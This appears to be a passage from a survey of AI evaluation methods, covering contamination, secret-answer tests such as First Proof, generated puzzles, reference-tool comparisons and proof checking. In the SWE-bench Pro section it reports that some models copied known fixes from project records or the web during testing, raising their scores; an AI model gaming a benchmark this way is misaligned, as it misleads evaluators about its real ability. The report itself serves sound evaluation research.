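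OpenAI then tested directly for memorized answers. It gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests for each task, and had it question three other models over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Another model judged the replies and checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for one task from a short extract of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another task. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix from its identification number alone.

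A model that recites a fix has almost certainly seen it, so recitation is strong evidence of contamination for those tasks. It doesn't measure how many points of a score come from memory, because a model that remembers an answer might have found it anyway. Failure to recite is only weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a problem, because training on a solution can help a model even if it can't repeat the text.

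A tester can measure the effect on the score by writing new problems that match the old ones and comparing the results. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Several models scored clearly lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

The comparison is valid only if the two sets are equally difficult, and it requires many problems. With 500 problems in each set and a true accuracy of 80% on both, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of up to about 5 points could be due to chance. Changing the numbers or names in an old problem takes less work than writing a new one, but having seen the original may still help the model.

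A model with access to tools can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from those records or the web in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

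Retrieval exaggerated the model's ability much less than one would expect from the number of copied answers. The model had retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%) and worked out another 32% by itself. If it had been unable to solve any of the tasks it looked up, its score would have dropped to about 32%. The score dropped only to 73.0%, so the model also solved about three quarters of the tasks it had looked up, assuming it could still solve those it had worked out before. The 73.0% could itself be too high or too low as a measure of ability, because Cursor's restrictions could not remove what the model had memorized in training and may have cut it off from documentation that a programmer would normally consult.

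Keeping the problems private helps against both forms of contamination, but somebody always has access. Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 250 with visible solutions than on the other 50, contamination would be a likely reason. This check is rough, because at scores near 87%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 10 points.

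### First Proof

Some testers use problems whose answers nobody has published yet. For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions that had come up in their own mathematics research. They had a proof of each, roughly five pages or less, that had never appeared online or in a talk. They posted encrypted copies of the proofs on a website and released readable ones on February 13, 2026, about a week after the questions. During that week anyone could try the questions with any system, including one that searched the internet.

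This first batch was an experiment in method. The organizers set no rules, did not grade the attempts and could not confirm that a system had worked without human help. They did publish comments on their own trials with GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The best answers to two of the ten questions were correct or essentially correct. Other answers had gaps, relied on false statements or solved an easier problem than the one asked.

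The trials also showed that a secret proof can rest on ideas that are already public. The best answer to the tenth question was better than the author's solution, but she found the answer's main idea in an existing paper. For the first question, the mathematician Martin Hairer had posted a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro wrongly cited this sketch as a detailed proof.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) turned the experiment into a formal benchmark with ten new problems. They asked contributors not to discuss the problems with any AI system, except in a controlled setting where the provider kept no data. The contributors tried their problems on several leading models in that setting, and the models solved none of the ten that the organizers selected. The organizers had dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it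 to a known result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

Four systems took part:

- OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro
- ProofCouncil, from a team led by researchers at ETH Zurich, which mainly uses GPT-5.5 Pro
- the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles, which also uses GPT-5.5 Pro
- Momus, from Princeton University, which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro

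The last three are harnesses, programs that call an existing model many times and combine the results. The organizers ran all four systems themselves. Each system received the ten problems once and had 24 hours to answer without further interaction. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 in total to run, and the Moonshot Harness cost $4,799.

About 30 specialists graded the 39 solutions (one of ProofCouncil's was lost to a technical fault). Each solution carried a random animal name, so the referees didn't know which system had written it. Two or three referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. A solution with a mathematical error could still pass with minor revisions if the referee was confident that an expert could fix the error without another review. The editors then settled on one verdict per solution.

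Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Two more had a solution that needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on the last, a problem in metric geometry. This total combines the results of four systems, so if they passed different problems, it overstates what any one of them achieved. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, seven successes in ten would give a 95% interval from about 35% to 93%. The organizers did not choose the problems at random but selected ones that went unsolved in earlier tests.

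*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as an assessment on "genuinely novel mathematics". This description fits some of the problems better than others. One system solved a problem on random differential equations with a new approach that impressed the referees. For the second problem, about a variant of the paper Möbius band, three systems adapted a proof that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published for a closely related problem. Two of them did not cite his paper. Schwartz had spent about four years, off and on, on the original problem, but expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new version fairly quickly. Adapting a known proof is a real ability, but testing it provides little evidence of how well a system can solve problems that have no close precedent.

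The third problem asked for which values of a probability p a certain inequality holds, and here even the key was incomplete. The contributors could prove the inequality only for p up to 10^−46, and suspected that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed their argument but proved the inequality for other values, including a family that appeared to be new, and the referees passed its answer with minor revisions. A program that compared the answer with the key would have failed it. Expert graders can credit a correct result that the key lacks, but they are too expensive to use on the hundreds of problems needed to usefully bound the failure rate. The organizers planned a third batch for August to October 2026.

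### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme claim

A scientific discovery can act as an unplanned secret-answer test if someone else has already made it but not published it. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria, involving a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of such enzymes, and 950 AI agents searched a large database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 enzymes, then narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one of them.

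Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. The group had not published the finding, but Mestre said in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that he and his colleagues had shared key findings with Claude, which they had used for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. He was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

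If Claude had no access to the Copenhagen findings, its agreement with them is good evidence of its ability, because it reached the same result as human specialists independently, and Anthropic's biologists could not have steered it towards an answer they didn't know. If Claude had learned of the findings from Mestre's conversations, the agreement may show only that it can recall them. Comparing the two results can't show which happened, because they match in both cases. Finding out would require an independent examination of the training data and of the instructions and records for the 950 agents. The Irish Times notes that Anthropic did not describe its precise prompts.

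NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Anthropic's denial is specific, but outsiders have not verified it. For its second batch, First Proof reduced this kind of doubt by restricting what contributors could tell an AI system. The Copenhagen group had no reason to take such precautions because it was not taking part in a test.

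Even if the two findings are independent, they confirm only that the pattern exists. Anthropic has not established what the system does or whether it can edit genes, and neither finding has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

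## Generated problems of rising difficulty

A program can write test problems and their answers together. To test multiplication, it draws two random numbers with a chosen number of digits, multiplies them and stores the product as the answer key. The number of digits sets the difficulty. A tester can produce 3,000 problems at each level with little more effort than 30, and no model has seen them because they didn't exist until the program ran. The generated key also tends to be more reliable than a handwritten one, as Vendrow and colleagues found with logic benchmarks. But a bug in the generator is more serious than a slip in a handwritten key, because it can spoil every problem at a level.

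Some problems have many correct answers, so storing one isn't enough. The program then checks the model's answer against the rules of the problem.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them to the third peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

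The number of disks determines the length of the shortest solution. The largest disk can move directly to the third peg only when the other n − 1 disks are all on the second. The player therefore moves n − 1 disks to the second peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

In the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution takes 1 move for one disk, 3 for two, 7 for three, and 2^n − 1 for n disks. Seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. The method is the same at every size, so adding disks mainly makes the solution longer.

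To grade an answer, a simulator keeps a list of the disks on each peg and carries out the model's moves in order. Before each move, it checks that both pegs exist, that the starting peg has a disk, that the named disk is on top, and that the disk won't land on a smaller one. Suppose a model solving three disks moves the smallest to the third peg and the middle one to the second. If it then tries to move the largest disk to the second peg, the simulator rejects the move and records that the third move failed. If every move is legal, the simulator compares the final position with the goal. It accepts solutions that are longer than necessary.

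### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known study of this kind, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The researchers wanted an alternative to published mathematics problems because of signs of contamination. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, a US mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better on the 2025 edition.

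They used four puzzles, each with its own simulator. The last column gives roughly where the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 moves | 7 to 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
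| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n | About 30 blocks |

The researchers mainly compared models with and without reasoning. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model 25 times at each size and counted an attempt as failed if it contained a wrong move.

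On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and both kinds fell to about zero at large sizes. 25 failures in 25 runs are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 11%, by the same calculation that bounds the failure rate when no failures are seen. The reasoning models wrote more working as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size where their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

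Two further experiments tested possible causes. Adding a step-by-step algorithm to the prompt made almost no difference on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens also made almost no difference, though that randomness might have caused occasional errors. The model failed at eight disks without randomness and solved 18.2% of attempts at that size with it.

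Accuracy should fall steeply with the number of disks even if the model is equally reliable on every move, because each extra disk more than doubles the number of moves. But this doesn't fully explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. It was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, a model with a constant error rate per move would solve eight disks, or 255 moves, about 66% of the time, but Claude's accuracy there was close to zero. Either it made more errors per move on larger towers, or it stopped writing out complete solutions.

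The Tower of Hanoi test also doesn't supply fresh problems, which is one advantage of generating them. The disks always start on the first peg, so there is only one problem at each size, and its solution follows a widely published method. The 25 attempts were repeats of that problem. A tester could get fresh problems by starting from a random legal arrangement of the disks. With ten disks, there are 3^10, or 59,049, such arrangements.

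### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse came from the experiment's design. The comment, dated June 10, 2025, credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Its first objection is that the longest solutions exceed the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks fits, at some 41,000 tokens, but the solution for 13 takes 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the concern and dropped towers of more than 12 disks from the revised paper. The limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens.

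Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short. A Twitter user called scaling01 repeated the Tower of Hanoi test and posted an output in which the model described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". This shows that some of the failures were shortened answers, but it doesn't show how many.

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually came long before the end. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves, but with twelve it failed before move 50. Stopping early would not make the moves already written illegal, so illegal moves this early are good evidence of real errors.

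The objection to River Crossing is stronger. The boat in the larger puzzles held three people, and six or more pairs are known to be unable to cross in such a boat. The simulator marked every attempt at these sizes wrong, and would have done the same to a model that correctly answered that there was no solution. The tester could have caught this with a short program, since each of the 12 people in six pairs and the boat can be on either bank, which gives only 2^13, or 8,192, arrangements to search. Shojaee and colleagues removed these sizes, explaining that a larger boat changes the structure of the puzzle, but did not say that the original problems were unsolvable.

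But the models already failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves using a two-person boat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around the fourth move. Neither the output limit nor the impossible puzzles explain these failures.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, which has 32,767 moves, instead of a list of the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a reliable success rate. The program is a textbook example, so a model may have memorized it. Still, the result fits Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help. The models probably knew the method already and had trouble carrying it out for hundreds of steps in text.

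Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Shojaee and colleagues reject programs because they want to test whether a model can follow the steps itself, much as a mathematics exam may forbid software. A user who only needs the moves would let the model write the program and run it.

In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, took the results as evidence that reasoning models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably", meaning on problems unlike their training data. The experiments didn't measure how similar the puzzles were to the training data, so his claim remains a conjecture. The programmer Simon Willison, who had only skimmed the paper, thought it showed that puzzles can grow until a model runs out of output tokens. That is true of towers of 13 or more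 disks but doesn't explain the failures on smaller ones.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that several reasoning models available in early 2025 made errors on solvable puzzles that were well within their output limits. It doesn't establish a fundamental limit on such models, and the puzzle sizes at which they failed don't show what models can do in 2026.

### Neighbouring problems

A tester can also keep a problem's difficulty roughly constant and vary its details, for example by following 17 × 24 with 17 × 26.

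*Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023) applies this idea to programming. It contains 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or text. One template asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list between two positions. Filling in 1 and 8 gives one question, and filling in 100 and 200 gives another that should be no harder. Each template has 100 sets of values, which makes 6,000 questions in total.

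The answer key was a template too. For each question, a program filled the same values into a set of tests and a correct solution. The model's code had to pass the tests and give the same results as the correct solution on random inputs.

The five models, including GPT-4, solved many templates for only some of the 100 settings, though they solved some templates for every setting and others for none. These gaps could be bad luck, so Honarvar and colleagues asked each question five times. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any question from a template. With one attempt each, it would fail about ten of the 100 questions by chance. With five attempts each, the chance that it fails any question all five times is only about 0.1%, so a question with five failures almost certainly marks a real weakness. When the researchers reduced the randomness in the models' output, the models had gaps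 on fewer templates, which suggests that some of the gaps had been due to chance.

These models are obsolete, but the problem has persisted. Dong and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-5 could satisfy a request but fail a close variant of it.

Random settings can miss the variants that cause the most trouble, so *LPDS* (logic-preserving difficulty scaling; Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searches for them. One of its templates describes a cook who peels a number of shrimps per minute and then fries them in batches. If the cook peels 6 per minute and fries batches of 30 for 10 minutes each, 90 shrimps take 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. If the cook peels 15 per minute and fries batches of 45 for 19 minutes each, 180 shrimps take 180/15 + (180/45) × 19 = 88 minutes. The second version requires the same reasoning but harder arithmetic.

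The search needs a way to score how difficult a variant is for a particular model. Mondorf and colleagues assume that a model's response to a difficult variant will look unlike its correct responses to other variants of the same template. One score counts the tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the response into the nearest correct one. The other, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing the response. It is calculated as

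(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the average activation vector for the response, μ is the mean of these vectors over 200 correct responses, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much they normally vary in each direction. A deviation therefore counts for more in a direction where correct responses hardly vary.

For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, a wrong answer received a higher Mahalanobis score than a right one 80% of the time on school mathematics, 78% on engineering and 74% on finance. Chance would give 50%, and a common measure of how improbable the model's output was did no better.

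The search starts with one version of a problem and changes one detail at a time, such as a name or a number. It uses a quick estimate to discard most of the candidates, then uses the slower distance score to choose which of the rest to develop further. These variants lowered accuracy up to five times as much as randomly chosen ones.

This makes the search useful for finding failures. But its results, like Csmith's bug counts, don't measure the failure rate a user should expect, and estimating that rate still requires a random sample. Mondorf and colleagues are right that such a sample can make a model look more robust than it is to a user who needs one of the bad variants.

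The Mahalanobis score requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't usually give outsiders. The tests used open models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with up to 72 billion parameters, so the factor of five may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

### A ladder with 76 rungs

*nocot-bench* (Nanda, 2026) tests models of 2026 on a much larger set of problems of rising difficulty. The models must solve them without a chain of thought, the working that a model normally writes before its answer. This condition is harder than Apple's because the model has to do all the intermediate steps internally.

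The benchmark has 76 levels, or rungs, in 19 subject areas. Programs generated most of the problems. In one task, the model gets a starting number and a list of steps. For example, it might start with 12 and follow these instructions:

- if the number is bigger than 10, subtract 9, otherwise double it
- if it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, add 5

The first step gives 3 and the second gives 8. The easiest rung has two or three steps, and the hardest has twelve.

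The main part of the ladder has 64 rungs that every model takes. To separate the best models, Nanda built harder rungs and gave them only to the top 35. A rung that no model can solve doesn't help rank them, so a hard rung was added only if at least two models scored significantly better than a guesser who always gives the rung's most common answer. Of 24 candidates, 12 passed. On each of the other 12, only one model beat the guesser.

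The threshold is low. Each hard rung has 20 problems, and the guesser would get 10% right on the twelve-step rung, so a model needs only five correct answers there to score significantly better. That rung's place on the ladder shows that at least two models can probably do better than guessing at twelve steps without written working, but it doesn't show that they can do so reliably.

Even that conclusion needs some caution because so many models took the test. If 35 models all guessed at a 10% success rate, the chance that at least two would get five or more right is about 45%. At 5%, the guesser's rate on most of the hard rungs, the chance is about 11%. Models that guess may do worse than the guesser because they don't know which answer is most common. Still, a rung that only just qualified could have done so by luck.

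The selection rule also limits how well the ladder can measure the best model, because it would exclude any problems that only that model could solve.

A separate test used questions that require a model to combine several facts, such as the year a book's author was born. Each fact is one hop. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* puts the limit without written working at roughly four to five hops for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, when some of the facts are fairly rare. The limit for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was two to three. Both tests show that the strongest models of 2026 can do several dependent steps without written working, but neither shows how far these models would get with the Tower of Hanoi if they could write out their working.

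### Size and difficulty

A generator controls the size of a problem exactly, but a larger problem isn't always harder. The benchmark estimates each rung's difficulty from the models' results, on a scale where zero is the average of the 64 main rungs and higher numbers are harder. *The NCRI domains* documents the tasks, so readers can compare these estimates with the generator's settings.

| Task | Setting, with estimated difficulty in brackets |
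|---|---|
| Follow a list of steps | 2–3 steps (+0.34), 6–8 (+4.83), 12 (+5.33) |
| Evaluate an arithmetic expression | 1–2 operations (−3.32), 8–12 (+3.68), 16 (+2.84), 26 (+3.21) |
| Find the string that breaks a grammar's rules | Depth 7 (+1.43), 8 (+1.06), 9 (+1.84) |
| Find the most common result in a list of sums | 36 sums (+3.03), 48 (+3.81), 64 (+3.76) |

In the first task, problems get harder as the number of steps rises. In the second, expressions with 26 operations were easier than those with 8 to 12. Some reversals like this may be noise, since each difficulty level has only 12 to 20 problems. But long expressions could plausibly be easier because parts of them may not affect the answer. In a sample problem with 16 operations, one part works out to zero, so a model can ignore the number multiplied by it.

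Sudoku has a similar complication. Its easiest rung uses 6 × 6 grids, although the ladder also includes 4 × 4 grids. The model has to fill in only one cell, and in the sample 6 × 6 problem that cell is the only blank in its row. Grid size hardly affects the difficulty if the answer is the one digit missing from a row.

A generator can also leave patterns that let a model avoid the intended work. In the original version of the task with a list of sums, no wrong result appeared more than twice, so a model could stop at the first result it saw three times, however long the list was. Another task gives distances between markers on a trail and asks which one is wrong. A model that simply checks three distances at a time can solve a larger share of these problems as the list grows. The tester has to look for such patterns before treating success at a higher setting as evidence of longer reasoning.

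Size is even less useful for comparing different kinds of problem. In Apple's experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than 100 correct moves on the Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web, so the models saw fewer of them in training. Lawsen instead cites the amount of search involved, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require choosing among many possibilities. Both explanations are plausible, and the number of moves doesn't measure either factor.

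Difficulty can also change while size stays the same. In another nocot-bench task, a customer changes a bakery order in five messages, and the model has to say which item ends up in a given position. When the messages name the items or positions directly, the estimated difficulty is −0.47. When at least one message uses a relative description, such as "the item right after the bagel", it rises to +1.42. Real orders and invoices can also be hard because of their wording, so a model's results on increasingly long puzzles predict its results on such work only to the extent that the work is hard because of its length.

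## Comparing a model with a reference tool

A problem generator provides answers only for the problems it creates. Problems from a textbook or a user's work often come without an answer key, but a trusted program may be able to solve them. The tester can then give the same problems to the model and this reference tool, and study the ones on which their answers differ.

### The comparison, step by step

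Suppose a tester checks a model's calculus against a reference tool, in this case a computer algebra system, which is a program that manipulates formulas. One problem is to integrate 2 sin x cos x.

The integral of 2 sin x cos x has several correct answers. Substituting u = sin x gives sin²x, substituting u = cos x gives −cos²x, and rewriting the integrand as sin 2x gives −½ cos 2x. These differ only by constants, since sin²x is 1 more than −cos²x and ½ more than −½ cos 2x. If the model returns sin²x and the tool returns −½ cos 2x, a program that compares the text wrongly reports an error. Comparing values at a single point fails too, because at x = 1 the answers are 0.708 and 0.208. Comparing derivatives works, because all three answers have the derivative 2 sin x cos x.

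The tester first chooses a tool that is reliable on the kind of problem being tested. The model must not use the same tool to answer, or the two will agree even where the tool is wrong.

Next, the tester needs inputs that both systems can handle. Many formulas, such as e^(−x²), have no integral in terms of ordinary functions. The tester can avoid these by differentiating random functions and using the derivatives as problems, which guarantees that each problem has an answer. But these problems aren't a random sample of the integrals that engineers meet.

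The tester then has to put the outputs in a common form. For integrals, the tester can differentiate the model's answer and subtract the original formula, which should leave zero. Algebra systems don't always recognize a complicated expression as zero, so the tester also evaluates the difference at several random points. One point isn't enough, because a wrong answer can happen to give zero there. For example, if the original formula is sin 2x, the wrong answer −cos 2x has the derivative 2 sin 2x, which equals sin 2x at x = 0 but not at x = 1.

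Computers round numbers, so even a correct answer may leave a tiny remainder. The tester has to set a tolerance that allows for rounding without hiding mistakes. A tolerance of 0.001 would accept the wrong answer sin²x + 0.0001x.

Somebody then sorts the remaining disagreements by cause.

| Cause | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The model answers −cos 2x | Counts a failure |
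| Tool error | The algebra system applies a rule where it doesn't hold | Corrects the result and rechecks others that used the rule |
| Ambiguous question | The integral of 1/x is ln x or ln \|x\|, depending on whether x can be negative | Rewrites the question and runs it again |
| Faulty comparison | The grader treats sin²x and −½ cos 2x as different answers | Fixes the grader and regrades every answer |

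It is also worth reading a sample of the agreements, because a comparison that is too lenient produces no disagreements to investigate.

Finally, the tester reduces each disagreement to a small case, as McKeeman's tools did with C programs. If the model gets the integral of 3x² + 2 sin x cos x + e^x wrong, the tester removes one term at a time and asks again. This takes more work with a language model, because its answers can vary between runs. If the model fails a shortened problem on 30% of attempts, the tester could see one correct answer and wrongly conclude that the removed term caused the failure. With ten attempts, the tester would see at least one failure 97% of the time.

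### Solving a problem and checking an answer

A tester can grade a model's integral by using the algebra system to differentiate it and comparing the result with the original function. This is often much easier than finding the integral, because differentiation follows a short list of rules that work on any ordinary formula, while integration may require a long search for a method. The tester can therefore also grade answers to problems that the algebra system can't solve.

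Factoring a number is much harder than checking its factors. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes many trial divisions, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. An ordinary computer can multiply two primes with hundreds of digits each almost instantly, but it can't find them from their product in any practical time. The factors are a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple program confirm an answer.

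Cook points out in *Automation and Validation* that an AI that is right 90% of the time can be very valuable if its user can identify the other 10%. With a checker, the user can discard wrong answers and try again. If failures were independent, three attempts would produce a correct answer 99.9% of the time. Models tend to fail repeatedly on the same problems, so retries help less than that, but the user still knows which problems remain unsolved.

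Cook distinguishes certificates from consistency checks, such as confirming that the money going into a transaction equals the money coming out. A correct answer must pass a consistency check, but a wrong one may pass too.

Some claims are harder to certify than others. The factor 83 proves that 8,051 isn't prime. A model's claim that 8,053 is prime needs a more complicated certificate, because a prime has no such factor.

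A formal planning task lists the possible actions, the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. A program called a validator simulates the model's plan step by step and rejects it at the first action whose conditions don't hold. "The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 study from Apple, used puzzle simulators that worked this way.

A validator doesn't need a solution of its own, so it can grade plans for tasks that no planning program has solved. But it can't confirm that a plan is the shortest possible or that a task has no solution. Confirming either requires a solver or a proof. Apple's simulator had neither when it marked every answer to the impossible River Crossing puzzles as wrong.

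### Programs as reference tools

An interpreter is the natural reference tool for questions about code. The tester shows the model a short program, asks what it prints, and runs the same program in the interpreter. If the program adds up the multiples of 3 from 1 to 10, the interpreter prints 18, and any other answer from the model is wrong. The tester can generate thousands of such problems and compare the outputs exactly.

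A harder version gives the model a description of the task instead of the code. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tried this with programming-contest problems and two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model read each problem, with up to three examples, and wrote up to three tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should produce.

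The researchers compared the models' outputs with those of programs that had passed the contest's own checks. For each of 114 problems, they used three such programs and counted only inputs on which all three agreed. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which they had lightly retrained, matched the programs' output 27.79% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B matched it 50.12% of the time. These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, because both models were small, Qwen3.5-9B ran with its reasoning switched off, and replies were limited to 1,024 tokens. But these two models' expected outputs were clearly too unreliable to serve as an answer key.

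One solution is to keep the model's inputs and take the outputs from an accepted program. Liang and colleagues call this a single-reference oracle and found that it can make tests look much better than they are.

Suppose a problem asks for the largest number in a list of one or more numbers, and the model proposes an empty list as a test. One accepted program prints 0 and another crashes. If the tester uses the first program as the oracle, they will wrongly count every crash on the empty list as a detected fault, because the problem rules out empty lists.

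To measure the effect, the researchers tried to improve the tests by adding small mechanical changes to the model's inputs. They scored each set of tests by the share of faulty contest submissions it caught, using different submissions to choose the tests and to score them. They first used one accepted program as the oracle. Then, for the multi-implementation audit, they froze the chosen tests, ran the other accepted programs on them, and removed every test on which any program crashed or disagreed.

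The table shows how many percentage points the changed inputs appeared to improve the tests by. The researchers used the 142 development problems while designing their method. The external problems are the 114 mentioned above.

| Problems and model | Gain with one reference program | Gain after the audit | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, Qwen2.5 | 10.58 | −0.02 | 10.60 |
| Development, Qwen3.5 | 13.38 | −1.47 | 14.85 |
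| External, Qwen2.5 | 11.58 | 2.12 | 9.46 |
| External, Qwen3.5 | 12.57 | 2.18 | 10.39 |

Most or all of the apparent improvement came from the oracle. Asking the model two more times produced as many candidate inputs as changing the existing ones, and it worked better, by between 6.01 and 18.83 points after the audit.

The audit has its own errors. Two doctoral students in software engineering examined 300 inputs that it had rejected, without knowing how the programs had handled them. Both students judged an estimated 94.41% of the rejected inputs invalid and 3.60% valid. If a valid input has only one correct output and the accepted programs disagree on it, at least one of them must be wrong. The audit discards such inputs, although they can be the most useful tests in the suite. It also keeps any test on which all the accepted programs make the same mistake. A tester with enough time should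 therefore investigate why the programs disagree on an input before deleting it.

### Proof checkers

A formal proof is a certificate that works for almost any mathematical claim. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small core program called the kernel can check every step. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so a model can guess at proofs and the kernel will reject the invalid ones.

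The kernel could have a bug, but Cook notes that a wrong result would get through only if its faulty proof happened to trigger that bug. He thinks the user is much more likely to be "trying to prove the wrong thing". While working for Amazon's drone program, he looked into formally verified software for avoiding collisions. The guarantee covered objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft rarely do.

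A small change in a definition can have the same effect. Suppose a shop wants to prove in Lean that a price minus a discount never falls below zero. If it declares both amounts to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean accepts the statement immediately, because its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The theorem is true in Lean, but with ordinary subtraction the discounted price could still be −2.

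Lean also lets users mark a missing step with the keyword "sorry" or add unproved assumptions as axioms. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) counts a formal proof as successful only if it contains neither. A program can search for both, but someone who understands the subject has to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

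On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version.

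OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The share with errors could be much higher, because specialists can't have examined most of the manuscripts in so short a time.

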